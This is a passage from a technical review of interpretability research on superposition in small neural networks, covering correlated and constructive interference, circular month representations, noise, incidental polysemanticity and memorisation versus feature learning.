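Elhage and colleagues then varied how often the three pairs were active. As the pairs became active more often, the two features in each pair merged, one pair at a time.

| Activation probability | Solution |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | hexagon, no pairs merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
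| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above about 0.5 | equivalent to principal component analysis |

When the model merges a pair of features, it stores only their first principal component, $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, the combination that varies most, and loses the difference $x_1 - x_2$. No decoder can then tell the two features apart, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the hidden layer could find only their shared direction.

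Elhage and colleagues concluded that principal component analysis and superposition are complementary strategies, and that correlation favours principal component analysis while sparsity favours superposition. In this experiment, density must be responsible for the merging, because the correlation between the members of a pair, $3(1-p)/(4-3p)$, falls as density rises, from 0.74 at $p = 0.05$ to 0.6 at $p = 0.5$.

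Both strategies can also appear in a single training run. With two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, the model first learned a linear solution resembling principal component analysis. It later separated the features and usually ended with an octahedron, in which each feature was opposite a feature from the other set. The path between these stages varied from run to run.

### Local orthogonal bases

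Correlated features also took nearly perpendicular directions in a larger model with two sets of ten correlated features and ten hidden dimensions. Each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis of the hidden space, so an input that activated only one set caused almost no interference, even though the model stored twenty features in ten dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might behave similarly. If so, researchers could look only at one kind of input, such as pictures of animals, and use ordinary linear methods as if the layer had no superposition. The toy model favours this idea because each set has exactly as many features as the layer has dimensions. In a ten-dimensional layer, a set of twenty features could not all have perpendicular directions.

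They also asked whether separately trained networks would group the same features together. If the groupings were random, one could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured something close to this in toy models with 6, 30 or 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. For each kind of correlation in the inputs, they trained ten models and scored how closely each pair matched in the angles between class directions, where 1 means the same pattern of angles.

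The average score was 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised it to 0.47 in the smallest models but to only about 0.25 in the larger ones. Correlations that linked all the inputs gave 0.80 to 0.92. So correlations can largely determine which features end up near each other, but most of the arrangement is still random when inputs are correlated only in pairs.

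### Words as features

Correlations in real data are much less tidy than in these sets. A word like "December" is associated with many others to different degrees. Prieto and colleagues capture such correlations with the word-presence features described earlier, in a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition.

The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the vocabulary excludes prepositions and other very common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, giving about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples. The samples don't record word order or repetition, but the correlations come from real writing.

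The network is the standard model, and all words have the same importance, whatever other words are present. Prieto and colleagues trained versions with different hidden widths, including 200, 800 and 1,000, with and without weight decay. They trained a version without the ReLU for comparison.

### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between correlated features can be constructive, meaning it moves the output closer to the correct value. In the usual account of superposition, interference is noise that the model should keep small or filter out.

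Suppose that two words each appear in 5% of passages and that each appears in 90% of the passages containing the other. The model has one dimension for both and stores them in the same direction, with $|w_1|^2 = |w_2|^2 = w_1\cdot w_2 = 1/2$. With zero bias, both outputs are

$$x'_1 = x'_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2.$$

When both words are present, each output is 1, and half of that value comes from interference. In the uncommon case where only one is present, both outputs are 1/2, which is wrong for both words. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the words, this readout explains a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of each word's variance. Here $\rho$ is about 0.89, so the share is about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for independent words.

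The same thing happens with many features if their variation is confined to $m$ dimensions. Principal component analysis then reconstructs every feature perfectly. When features are measured from their averages, the interference on feature $i$ is exactly $(1-|w_i|^2)\,x_i$, the part of the signal that the feature's own direction does not supply. Text does not meet this condition exactly, but a modest number of principal components captures much of the variation in word use, and the rest remains as error.

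Using interference this way also allows smaller weights. A model that filters out interference needs directions of length about 1, so the sum of all $|w_i|^2$ is roughly the number of words it represents, up to 10,000. For a projection onto $m$ principal components, the sum is exactly $m$. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it should push even a ReLU model towards the projection, especially when $m$ is small.

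#### The role of the bias

Constructive interference can cause false positives, because "December" and "day" often appear without "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative bias reduce this risk. As a made-up example, suppose that "Christmas" has $|w|^2 = 0.6$, that its direction has a dot product of 0.4 with the directions for "December" and "day", and that its bias is $-0.4$. These values give the following outputs.

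| Words present | Sum before bias | Output for "Christmas" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Christmas, December | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Christmas, December, day | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| December | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| December, day | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The bias removes the false positive from "December" alone and halves the one from "December" and "day" together, but it also makes the output weak when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

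The trained models behaved much like this. Given an input containing only "Christmas", the model's output for the word was about 0.2. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas", the other words moved the output closer to 1. The same was true of 81% of the samples containing "Beatles" and all of those containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure.

On ordinary text, the model explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames, but it explained almost none when each word appeared alone. So it had learned to infer these words largely from the words around them. This lowers the loss, but it means that a good reconstruction score does not show that the model stores a word separately from its usual context.

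### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Prieto and colleagues use these two ways of handling interference to divide superposition into two kinds. A feature in superposition is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder recovers it to within the chosen tolerance, and in *nonlinear superposition* if only a nonlinear decoder does. The antipodal pair in the earlier two-feature example is in nonlinear superposition when its features are rare, since only a readout with a ReLU recovers them well. The two highly correlated words above are in linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.1.

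In a synthetic experiment, a model switched from one kind to the other as its hidden dimensions increased. Prieto and colleagues generated twelve on-off features arranged in a cycle, like months, so that each was most often active alongside its neighbours. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circular arrangement as the linear model. With six to ten, it stored the features in antipodal pairs instead. With twelve, every feature had its own direction.

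The switch came at six dimensions, as expected, because that is the fewest that can hold twelve features without any positive overlap. Features on opposite sides of the cycle are rarely active together, so they make good antipodal partners. The data were also quite dense, with about four of the twelve features active at once under the default settings Prieto and colleagues list for their synthetic data. The 2022 experiments with correlated pairs had already shown that density pushes models towards principal components, so the circular solutions probably depend on density as well as correlation.

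In a text model of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, using 0.5 as the threshold for successful recovery. The words in linear superposition were the most frequent. The remaining 5,400 or so words presumably fell below that threshold with both kinds of decoder.

That last detail makes the count harder to interpret. Frequent words tend to get more space in the representation, and a linear decoder can also recover a word that has a dimension almost to itself. Even a nearly perpendicular direction counts as superposition under their definition, so a word can be in linear superposition without much constructive interference from its neighbours. The comparison between words in context and words alone is better evidence for constructive interference.

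### How incomplete was the earlier account?

Prieto and colleagues present their results as filling a gap in the standard picture, in which interference is purely harmful and features spread out into regular shapes. That picture fits the 2022 experiments with independent features well. But Elhage and colleagues had also reported that correlated features lie side by side when they cannot be perpendicular, that models tend to have positive rather than negative interference between them, and that superposition gradually gives way to principal component analysis.

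The hexagon even contains constructive interference, at least in theory. With $|w_i|^2 = 0.8$ and biases of $-0.1$, when one pair is active, each feature's own signal averages 0.4, its partner adds an average of 0.2 and the bias subtracts 0.1, which gives the correct average of 0.5. The average squared error on such inputs is about 0.04, half the 0.083 from merging each pair. The partner's signal and the negative bias therefore work together much as they do for "Christmas".

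In a footnote about the earlier pairs, Prieto and colleagues point out that every principal component in the 2022 design carries substantial variance, so principal component analysis makes the two members of a pair indistinguishable. With three pairs in two dimensions, for example, two components capture at most 58% of the variance. For a cycle, however, two components are enough to put all twelve months in different places.

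The text experiment therefore mainly strengthens the evidence that these arrangements matter, and adds less to the list of possible arrangements. It shows constructive interference among thousands of features whose correlations nobody designed, measures how much context helps individual words, and links the effect to weight decay. It also shows that a single model can rely on context for some words while keeping others nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues had treated side-by-side features mainly as a fallback for crowded layers and had not measured whether the overlap improved reconstruction.

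When Prieto and colleagues put more text into each sample, a linear readout could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output. They attribute this to stronger shared structure, and fewer principal components did explain 95% of the variance. But longer samples also contain more words, so correlation and density increased together, which leaves the cause unclear. Prieto and colleagues say they do not yet have a full mathematical account of when each way of handling interference dominates.

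Ivanov and colleagues call interference incidental when features overlap because they rarely occur together, as in antipodal pairs of unrelated features, and structural when features overlap because they are related, as with "December" and "Christmas." An Alignment Forum post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued more generally that even a perfect list of features and their meanings would not explain a layer's activations, because the placement of the feature directions has structure of its own.

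### Clusters of related words

If words that occur together have overlapping directions, words on the same topic should end up close together. Prieto and colleagues checked this with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close. At a width of 200, verbs, names and sports terms formed separate clusters. Terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups within a cluster of scientific words. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

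This matches the predicted effect of a narrow layer and of weight decay. The clusters also appeared with two other visualisation methods and in models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Researchers have found similar clusters of related features in language models, which would be hard to explain if training always minimised overlap.

Words can form meaningful clusters even when the model represents them poorly. Words for which the model explained less than 30% of the variance still clustered with related words, although they could not be recovered individually.

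### The circle of months

In WikiText, months that are close in the calendar appear together more often than months that are far apart. "January", for example, appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". When Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the data for the twelve months, the first two components arranged them in a circle in calendar order. The twelve directions learned by a ReLU model of width 1,000 formed the same circle, and a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance.

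Seasonal words lie near the months in which people use them, so "December" raises the output for "Christmas". A passage that lists all twelve months does not produce a false "Christmas", because the months' directions are spread evenly around a circle and their contributions nearly cancel.

These structures depend on the layer's width. As the layer widened, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another and no longer formed a circle, while the rarer Roman numerals stayed in order. This fits the earlier finding that frequent features get more room.

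#### Why a circle?

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings. They assumed that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of months between them. The matrix of these values for all twelve months then has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, with entries

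$$\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi k i}{12}$$

for month $i$ and a whole number $k$. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the time between months, the waves with $k = 1$ have the largest eigenvalue. They become the first two coordinates of the embedding and place the months on a circle. Waves with larger $k$ add ripples in other dimensions, and Prieto and colleagues saw such a ripple in the third component of their month directions.

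The assumption that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them holds fairly well in real text. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured co-occurrence in a Wikipedia extract of 17 million tokens. The average co-occurrence at each interval explained 87% of the variation among individual pairs of months. They also extended the theory to other symmetries and correctly predicted the arrangement of major and minor chords in embeddings trained on Bach chorales.

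Karkada and colleagues still obtained a circle of months in the right order after setting aside all the month–month entries in the co-occurrence matrix, so the circle does not depend only on how often months appear with each other. They used 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a 25,000-word vocabulary. They explain that many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal and carry enough information to place the months. This supports the idea that the geometry comes from shared structure across the vocabulary, which pairs of correlated features cannot reproduce.

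#### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months in similar circles. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes a certain number of days after another. So a model can use a circle to compute even if the circle comes from word statistics.

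A circle can also appear without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once, so that no two numbers occurred together more often than any other two. The numbers still formed circles, because the network used their sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the directions carrying these values, and 3% when they removed those directions.

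Prieto and colleagues call a feature value-coding if the position along its direction represents a number, such as a cosine. A presence-coding feature only indicates whether something is present, such as a word in a passage. Presence-coding features need correlated data and a limited number of dimensions to form a circle, while value-coding features can form one without superposition. They suggest distinguishing the two kinds of circle by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features are active together.

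The weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B looks more like a set of separate features than a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the model's activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Positions between days also don't seem to represent times of day, with "late on Monday" partway to Tuesday. Mentioning a clock time moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and moving the representation along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted.

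The activations also fell into seven clusters in ordinary web text, with few points between them. One would expect this if each weekday is a presence-coding feature and word statistics determine the order of the days, but Gupta and colleagues did not test where the circle comes from.

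## Feature magnitude and three sources of noise

The word features in the text experiment are always 0 or 1, but many properties of real inputs vary in degree. A review can be mildly or bitterly negative, and an edge in a photograph can be faint or sharp. In their 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave every feature the same range of values, so no feature was typically larger than another. Dropping a larger feature adds more to the loss. Whether changing a feature's magnitude has the same effect as changing its frequency or importance depends on the biases, on how often features are active together, and on noise.

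### Importance, frequency and magnitude in the loss

Let $s_i$ be the root mean square of feature $i$'s value when it is active, and let $p_i$ be its activation probability. If features are rare and all biases are zero, inputs with a single active feature contribute about

$$L_1=\sum_i p_i s_i^2\Big[I_i\,(1-|w_i|^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\Big]$$

to the loss of the standard model. Frequency and magnitude appear only in the product $p_i s_i^2$, so doubling a feature's values has the same effect as making it four times as frequent. The product multiplies both the benefit of representing feature $i$ and the harm that feature $i$ does to others. Importance multiplies the same benefit, but it also multiplies the harm that feature $i$ receives from others.

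For one pair of features, the interference terms add up to

$$(p_i s_i^2 I_j + p_j s_j^2 I_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

If all features start out alike, making one of them four times as important, four times as frequent or twice as large changes $L_1$ in exactly the same way. Its benefit quadruples, and the penalty for a positive overlap with any other feature rises by a factor of 2.5. The settings differ when a feature is high on one and low on another. A feature with twice the usual magnitude and a quarter of the usual importance has the usual benefit, but the penalty for its positive overlaps is 4.25/2, or about 2.1, times the usual penalty.

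With nonzero biases, frequency and magnitude are no longer equivalent. Suppose one feature has the value 1 on 4% of inputs and another has the value 2 on 1% of inputs, so both have $p s^2 = 0.04$. If each has a dot product of 0.3 with a neighbour, then with zero bias each adds 0.0036 to the neighbour's expected error. A bias of $-0.3$ on the neighbour removes the smaller feature's interference completely but only halves the larger feature's, from 0.6 to 0.3.

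A bias also makes the spread of a feature's values matter, because a longer feature direction can exactly compensate for a negative bias at only one value. This explains why, in Guo and colleagues' results, the loss of wide models depends mainly on the variance of active values, while the loss from dropping a feature depends on their mean square.

#### Two features of different sizes

Co-activation separates the three settings even when every bias is zero. Take two independent features that share one dimension as an antipodal pair, $W = [1, -1]$, and let each have a fixed value when active, $s_1$ or $s_2$. As before, both readouts are too low by the smaller value when both features are active, so the expected loss is

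$$p_1p_2\,(I_1+I_2)\,\min(s_1,s_2)^2.$$

In the table, feature 1 has activation probability 0.05, value 1 and importance 1. Feature 2 is identical in the first row, and each later row changes one of its settings.

| Feature 2 | Loss if the model drops it | Loss if the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as feature 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 4 times as important | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| 4 times as frequent | 0.2 | 0.02 |
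| Twice as large | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 1/100 as important | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| 1/100 as frequent | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 1/10 as large | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Dropping any of the last three versions of feature 2 adds the same small amount to the loss, but only the unimportant version should be dropped, because it wipes out feature 1's full-sized, important signal when both are active. The small version changes feature 1's readout by only 0.1, and the rare version seldom changes it. In this model, the small version is worth storing however small its values are, as long as feature 1's activation probability is below 1/2.

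### Separate weights for writing and reading

A small feature differs from an unimportant one partly because the standard model has tied weights, meaning it uses the same matrix for writing and reading. Henighan and colleagues think separate weights represent most real networks more faithfully.

Suppose the model writes feature $i$ along $w_i$ and reads it along a different vector $v_i$, and write its value as $x_i = s_i z_i$, where $z_i$ has a typical size of 1. The model can absorb the factor $s_i$ by replacing $w_i$ with $s_iw_i$, $v_i$ with $v_i/s_i$ and $b_i$ with $b_i/s_i$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(sa) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ for any positive $s$, the error on feature $i$ becomes

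$$I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2 = I_i s_i^2\,(z_i-z'_i)^2,$$

where $z'_i$ is the output of the rescaled model. A feature of magnitude $s$ is therefore exactly equivalent to a feature of magnitude 1 whose importance is $s^2$ times as large. This holds for any frequencies and correlations.

In the tied model, the same vector would have to become both $s_i$ times longer and $s_i$ times shorter, which is impossible unless $s_i = 1$. A model with separate weights can store the unimportant feature from the table with a weight of $-0.1$, so that $h = x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and multiply $h$ by $-10$ to read the feature. The loss from sharing then falls from 0.0025 to 0.00005, the same as for the small feature. A tied model that uses a vector of length 0.1 recovers only 1% of feature 2's value. The boundary between dropped and shared features in the 2022 phase diagrams therefore depends partly on the tied weights.

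Separate weights help partly because they can be scaled freely. Shi and colleagues compared linear readouts for uncorrelated features of equal variance, stored as evenly spread unit vectors. Reading along the feature directions gives $n/m$ times the error of the best linear readout. For a pentagon, the total error is 7.5 times the variance of one feature when reading along the feature directions, and 3 times with the best readout. The best readout uses the same five directions, shortened to 2/5 of their length.

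In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, every feature has variance 1, so magnitude is not a separate setting. Under the same substitution, a feature with standard deviation $s$ acts like a feature with variance 1 whose coefficient in the target is $s^2$ times as large. The marginal benefit of capacity grows with the square of that coefficient, so doubling a feature's values raises the benefit sixteenfold, compared with fourfold in a reconstruction loss.

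Without noise, the model can store a feature with an arbitrarily small weight. With $h = x_1 - 0.001x_2$ and a gain of 1,000 to recover feature 2, feature 2 would hardly disturb feature 1. Noise in the hidden layer prevents this because the gain multiplies the noise too. If the noise in $h$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, a gain of 10 produces an output error of 0.1, and a gain of 1,000 produces an error of 10.

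### Noise in the input

Noise added to the input limits rescaling in a different way. If every input coordinate has noise of the same size, a larger feature has a better signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing the feature's values by $s$ also divides its noise by $s$, so the rescaled problem no longer matches one in which the feature has magnitude 1 and extra importance.

Suppose two features are each active with probability 0.05. Feature A has value 2 and importance 1, and feature B has value 1 and importance 4. Without noise, outputting either feature's average instead of its actual value adds 0.19 to the loss, so a linear model with room for only one does equally well storing either. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each input and the model has to output the clean values, the best linear readout explains a share $V/(V+0.25)$ of a feature's variance $V$, which is 43% for A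 but only 16% for B. Storing A then lowers the loss by 0.082, and storing B lowers it by 0.030.

Input noise also makes overlap between feature directions more costly. Suppose each input coordinate carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The readout for feature $i$ picks up noise from every coordinate whose feature direction overlaps with $w_i$. Before the ReLU, its total variance is

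$$\sigma^2\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2=\frac{\sigma^2|w_i|^4}{D_i},$$

by the definition of dimensionality $D_i$. For unit vectors, an antipodal pair doubles the noise on each readout, and a pentagon multiplies it by 2.5. With 10,240 features spread evenly through 1,024 dimensions, the factor is 10. Sparsity does not help, because the noise is present on every input even when the features are not. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each hidden dimension, by contrast, adds $\sigma^2|w_i|^2$ to the variance of the readout, regardless of how many other directions overlap with $w_i$.

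#### A model with faint background activity

In an informal 2025 experiment, two interpretability researchers used small feature values as a kind of input noise. Their model compressed 100 features into two dimensions and expanded them again without a ReLU. Each training input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. The other features could also be active, but only at values between 0 and 0.1. The loss included only the squared error on the target feature.

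The researchers tested the model by switching on one feature at a time and checking whether that feature's output was the highest. In their main example, more than 99% of training inputs had some background activity, and the model passed the test for 31 of the 100 features. Without background activity, it was fairly easy to get more than 50. The model failed when a neighbouring direction was slightly longer than the right one. The researchers concluded that superposition does not always need a nonlinearity, but they had spent only about 30 hours on the work and were not confident in the findings.

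Commenters objected that this loss removes the main difficulty, which is keeping inactive features from appearing active. One reported that researchers at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had tried almost the same loss and found it made the task unrealistically easy.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose 100 unit vectors are evenly spaced around a circle and one feature is active at full strength. Its own output is correct, so the target loss is zero, but its two neighbours each have an output of 0.998. The squared errors of the 99 inactive features add up to 49, whereas a model that output zero for every feature would have a total squared error of 1. Without background activity, the target loss depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the biases, so training does not push the directions apart.

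The researchers replied that real models may have good ways of handling interference, and acknowledged that selecting one output for the loss acts as a hidden nonlinearity. They had partly based the design on cross-entropy, which uses only the probability of the correct answer, but cross-entropy does penalise high scores for wrong answers because the probabilities must add up to 1. The experiment shows that a plane can hold many directions that can be told apart by *comparing* outputs, but not that a linear readout can recover the features' values when the model has to get the zeros right too.

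### Noise in the hidden layer

Noise in the hidden layer can produce polysemantic neurons even when there is a neuron available for every feature. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* They attribute it to random initial weights, which can tie two unrelated features to the same neuron by chance. Training then strengthens the tie. They found that this can happen for several reasons, including noise in the neurons and regularisation, an extra loss term that penalises large weights or activations.

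*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same idea, works through the case of regularisation in detail. The model is a version of the standard one without biases, and its width $m$ is at least the number of features $n$. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the absolute value of each hidden activation:

$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-|w_i|^2)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\lambda\sum_k|w_{ik}|\Big],$$

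where $w_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. At first every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Up to a constant factor, training increases the size of each weight at a rate of $(1-|w_i|^2)\,|w_{ik}|$, which is proportional to the weight itself, while the penalty reduces it at the constant rate $\lambda$. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-|w_i|^2)$ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. As $|w_i|$ approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one is left. The neuron that started with the largest weight usually wins the feature.

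Two features have the same winning neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights to it have the same sign, they interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, and both features stay. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features and half of these collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

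$$\frac{n^2}{2}\times\frac1m\times\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and widths from 256 to 4,096 agreed well with this formula. It predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and about 4 at the largest, which has 16 neurons per feature.

A layer with as many dimensions as features does not need superposition, but avoiding incidental polysemanticity by widening the layer would take a number of neurons comparable to the square of the number of features. The report suggests intervening in training instead. One could copy a neuron that represents two features, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy ends up representing one feature.

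A reader pointed out in the comments that the result depends on the training data. If two features were sometimes active together, storing them as an antipodal pair would cause errors that separate neurons avoid. The reader expected polysemanticity to drop sharply, perhaps to zero, when co-activation was common enough. The researchers agreed this was worth testing, but thought that most pairs of unrelated features are so rarely active together that the effect would persist. The penalty they used is also uncommon in practice.

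#### When noise rewards sharing

In the regularised model, features share a neuron by accident, and training fails to separate them. Noise in the hidden layer can also make sharing advantageous. Suppose that each neuron has independent noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, that biases are zero, and that two features are each active with probability $p$ at value 1.

If the features have separate neurons and only feature 1 is active, the readout for feature 2 should be zero but contains noise. The ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/2$. If the features form an antipodal pair on one neuron, the readout for feature 2 is about $-1$ before the ReLU, so the noise almost never makes it positive. Sharing saves about $\sigma^2/2$ whenever exactly one feature is active, and costs about 2 when both are. The saving is larger when

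$$2p\times\frac{\sigma^2}{2}>2p^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the features would have to be active on fewer than about 0.5% of inputs. A negative bias can also remove the noise, so the effect should be weaker in models with biases.

This calculation explains why noise can favour opposite directions, but not why those directions would align with individual neurons. Independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron has the same distribution in every direction, so its effect is the same however the hidden layer is rotated. Alignment with neurons has to come from something else, such as noise with a different distribution, a penalty on activations or an activation function in the hidden layer.

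Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training a network to handle random noise is equivalent to adding three terms to its loss. The resulting neurons were active on few inputs and specialised in features with high variance. This specialisation matches the example of features A and B, where noise made the higher-variance feature more worth storing.

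### Noise from a finite sample

Henighan and colleagues studied the accidental patterns in a finite sample using $n = 10{,}000$ equally important features, two hidden dimensions and training sets of different sizes $T$. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so a typical example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1 and trained the standard model for 50,000 steps, using the whole training set at each step.

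With a small training set, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors $h = Wx$ of the $T$ training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The model had stored data points the way earlier models stored features. Henighan and colleagues applied the dimensionality formula to the examples' hidden vectors and found that each example had a dimensionality of $2/T$.

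The earlier results on correlated features suggest why. In a set of 30 examples, most of the 10,000 features never occur, and nearly all the others occur once. The ten or so features of one example are always active together in the training data, so the model can merge them into a single direction without increasing its training loss. If one of these features later appears in a new combination, the model will partly reproduce the old example.

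#### How a plane can store many examples

Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the standard model could use two dimensions to memorise any number of examples that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Because feature values are never negative, two examples are perpendicular only if they share no active features. Here two random examples share a feature only about 1% of the time.

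Place the hidden vectors of $T$ such examples at equal angles on a circle of radius $r$. Reading out the features of one example then gives the strongest response at that example and the next strongest at its two neighbours, where it is weaker by a factor of $\cos(2\pi/T)$. A negative bias that just cancels the response at the neighbours also cancels it everywhere else on the circle. The signal that remains has the right size if

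$$r^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}.$$

$r^2$ is about 1.4 for five examples and about 46 for 30. The vectors must become longer as the examples get closer together, because the bias removes nearly all of the signal. In the trained models, the vectors were longest at around 30 examples. Henighan and colleagues trained the models with weight decay, which penalises such long vectors.

The polygons are cleanest when the examples have similar magnitudes and share few features. With tied weights, an example twice as long as the others would need its own scale for writing and reading, which the shared matrix cannot provide. Henighan and colleagues therefore rescaled the data. They point out that separate weights would make rescaling unnecessary, though the hidden vectors would then differ in length.

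#### From data points to features

With a large training set, the model stored features instead. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the rest. Most examples contain no more than one of these five features, so their hidden vectors also traced out a pentagon. Between the two regimes, at roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, neither the features nor the data points had a clear structure.

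The error on new data was highest in this middle region. As the training set grew, the average test loss rose, then fell once the models learned features. This is an example of *double descent*, in which more data or a larger model worsens performance before improving it. Researchers often study double descent with training data that contain wrong answers, but here every target equaled its input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the errors to the compression itself, since no two-dimensional model can reproduce 10,000 features.

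The effect was small with two hidden dimensions. The test loss peaked at about 1.01, and a model that always output zero would have a loss of exactly 1, because every example has length 1. Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of hidden dimensions and found regions where more data or more dimensions increased the test loss. In models with four dimensions, less weight decay and longer training both made the bump in test loss larger, while strong weight decay removed it.

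Two outside researchers replicated the work. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with a tenth as many features, less sparse data and several other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but with different boundaries. Features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss in the middle region reached 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the differences, so it is much better established that the transition exists than where it occurs or how high the test loss rises.

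Jermyn also tested two explanations for when a model starts to learn features. The first is that a model needs several examples of each feature, in different combinations, to distinguish it from the features around it. Consistent with this, models trained at very different activation probabilities all began to learn features when each one occurred about ten times in the training set ($T \approx 10/p$), though the match was less clean in models with more hidden dimensions. The second is that the plane runs out of room for data points because weight decay limits the length of the vectors. Stronger weight decay should then make models switch to learning features earlier, but it had no visible effect.

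#### Repeated examples

In a large training set, a data point can also displace features if it occurs more than once. In one of Jermyn's runs, one of the 30,000 training examples appeared five times, and the model stored it alongside four features instead of the usual five. When more than five examples were repeated, the model stored five of them and no ordinary features.

Jermyn estimated the number of repeats required by comparing benefits. A feature of typical magnitude $A$ occurs about $Tp$ times in the training set, so learning it is worth roughly $ATp$. An example has about $np$ active features, so memorising one that appears $R$ times is worth roughly $RAnp$. Memorising is worth more when

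$$R>\frac{T}{n},$$

up to a constant factor. Magnitude and activation probability both cancel, because they raise the two benefits equally. The trained models were noisy but roughly followed $R = 0.4\,T/n$ for the larger training sets. With smaller ones they needed more repeats than this.

Data points are easier to work with than features in a real network because researchers already know what they are. Chris Olah looked for memorised examples in a small handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. He adapted the dimensionality measure to find, for each training image, the direction that best separates it from all the others. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah thought the network might have memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

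## Experiments with several interacting scales

In the experiments on noise, the randomness came from the input, the hidden layer, the initial weights or a small training sample. In an informal experiment from January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira of Principles of Intelligence found irregular weights with a different source. They trained a network on effectively unlimited data in which every feature had the same statistics. The trained weights still looked partly random, and the researchers traced this to the way features had to share neurons.

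The explanation involves two scales, or characteristic sizes. The larger is the spacing between clusters of weights, and the smaller is the spread of the weights within a cluster.

### Removing noise from a sparse input

The network's task is to remove noise from a vector. The clean vector has two or three entries equal to 1, and the rest are 0. The input is this vector with a small Gaussian random number added to every entry. To recover the clean vector, the network in effect has to round each entry to the nearest whole number.

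Rounding one number is easy, but this network has to round thousands of entries through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than entries. The noise also adds up across entries. If each of 3,072 entries had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the total squared size of the noise would be about 7.7, while two active features would contribute only 2.

The output for feature $i$ is

$$x'_i=\sum_k v_{ik}\,\phi\Big(\sum_j w_{jk}\,x_j\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=\tanh(z)^3,$$

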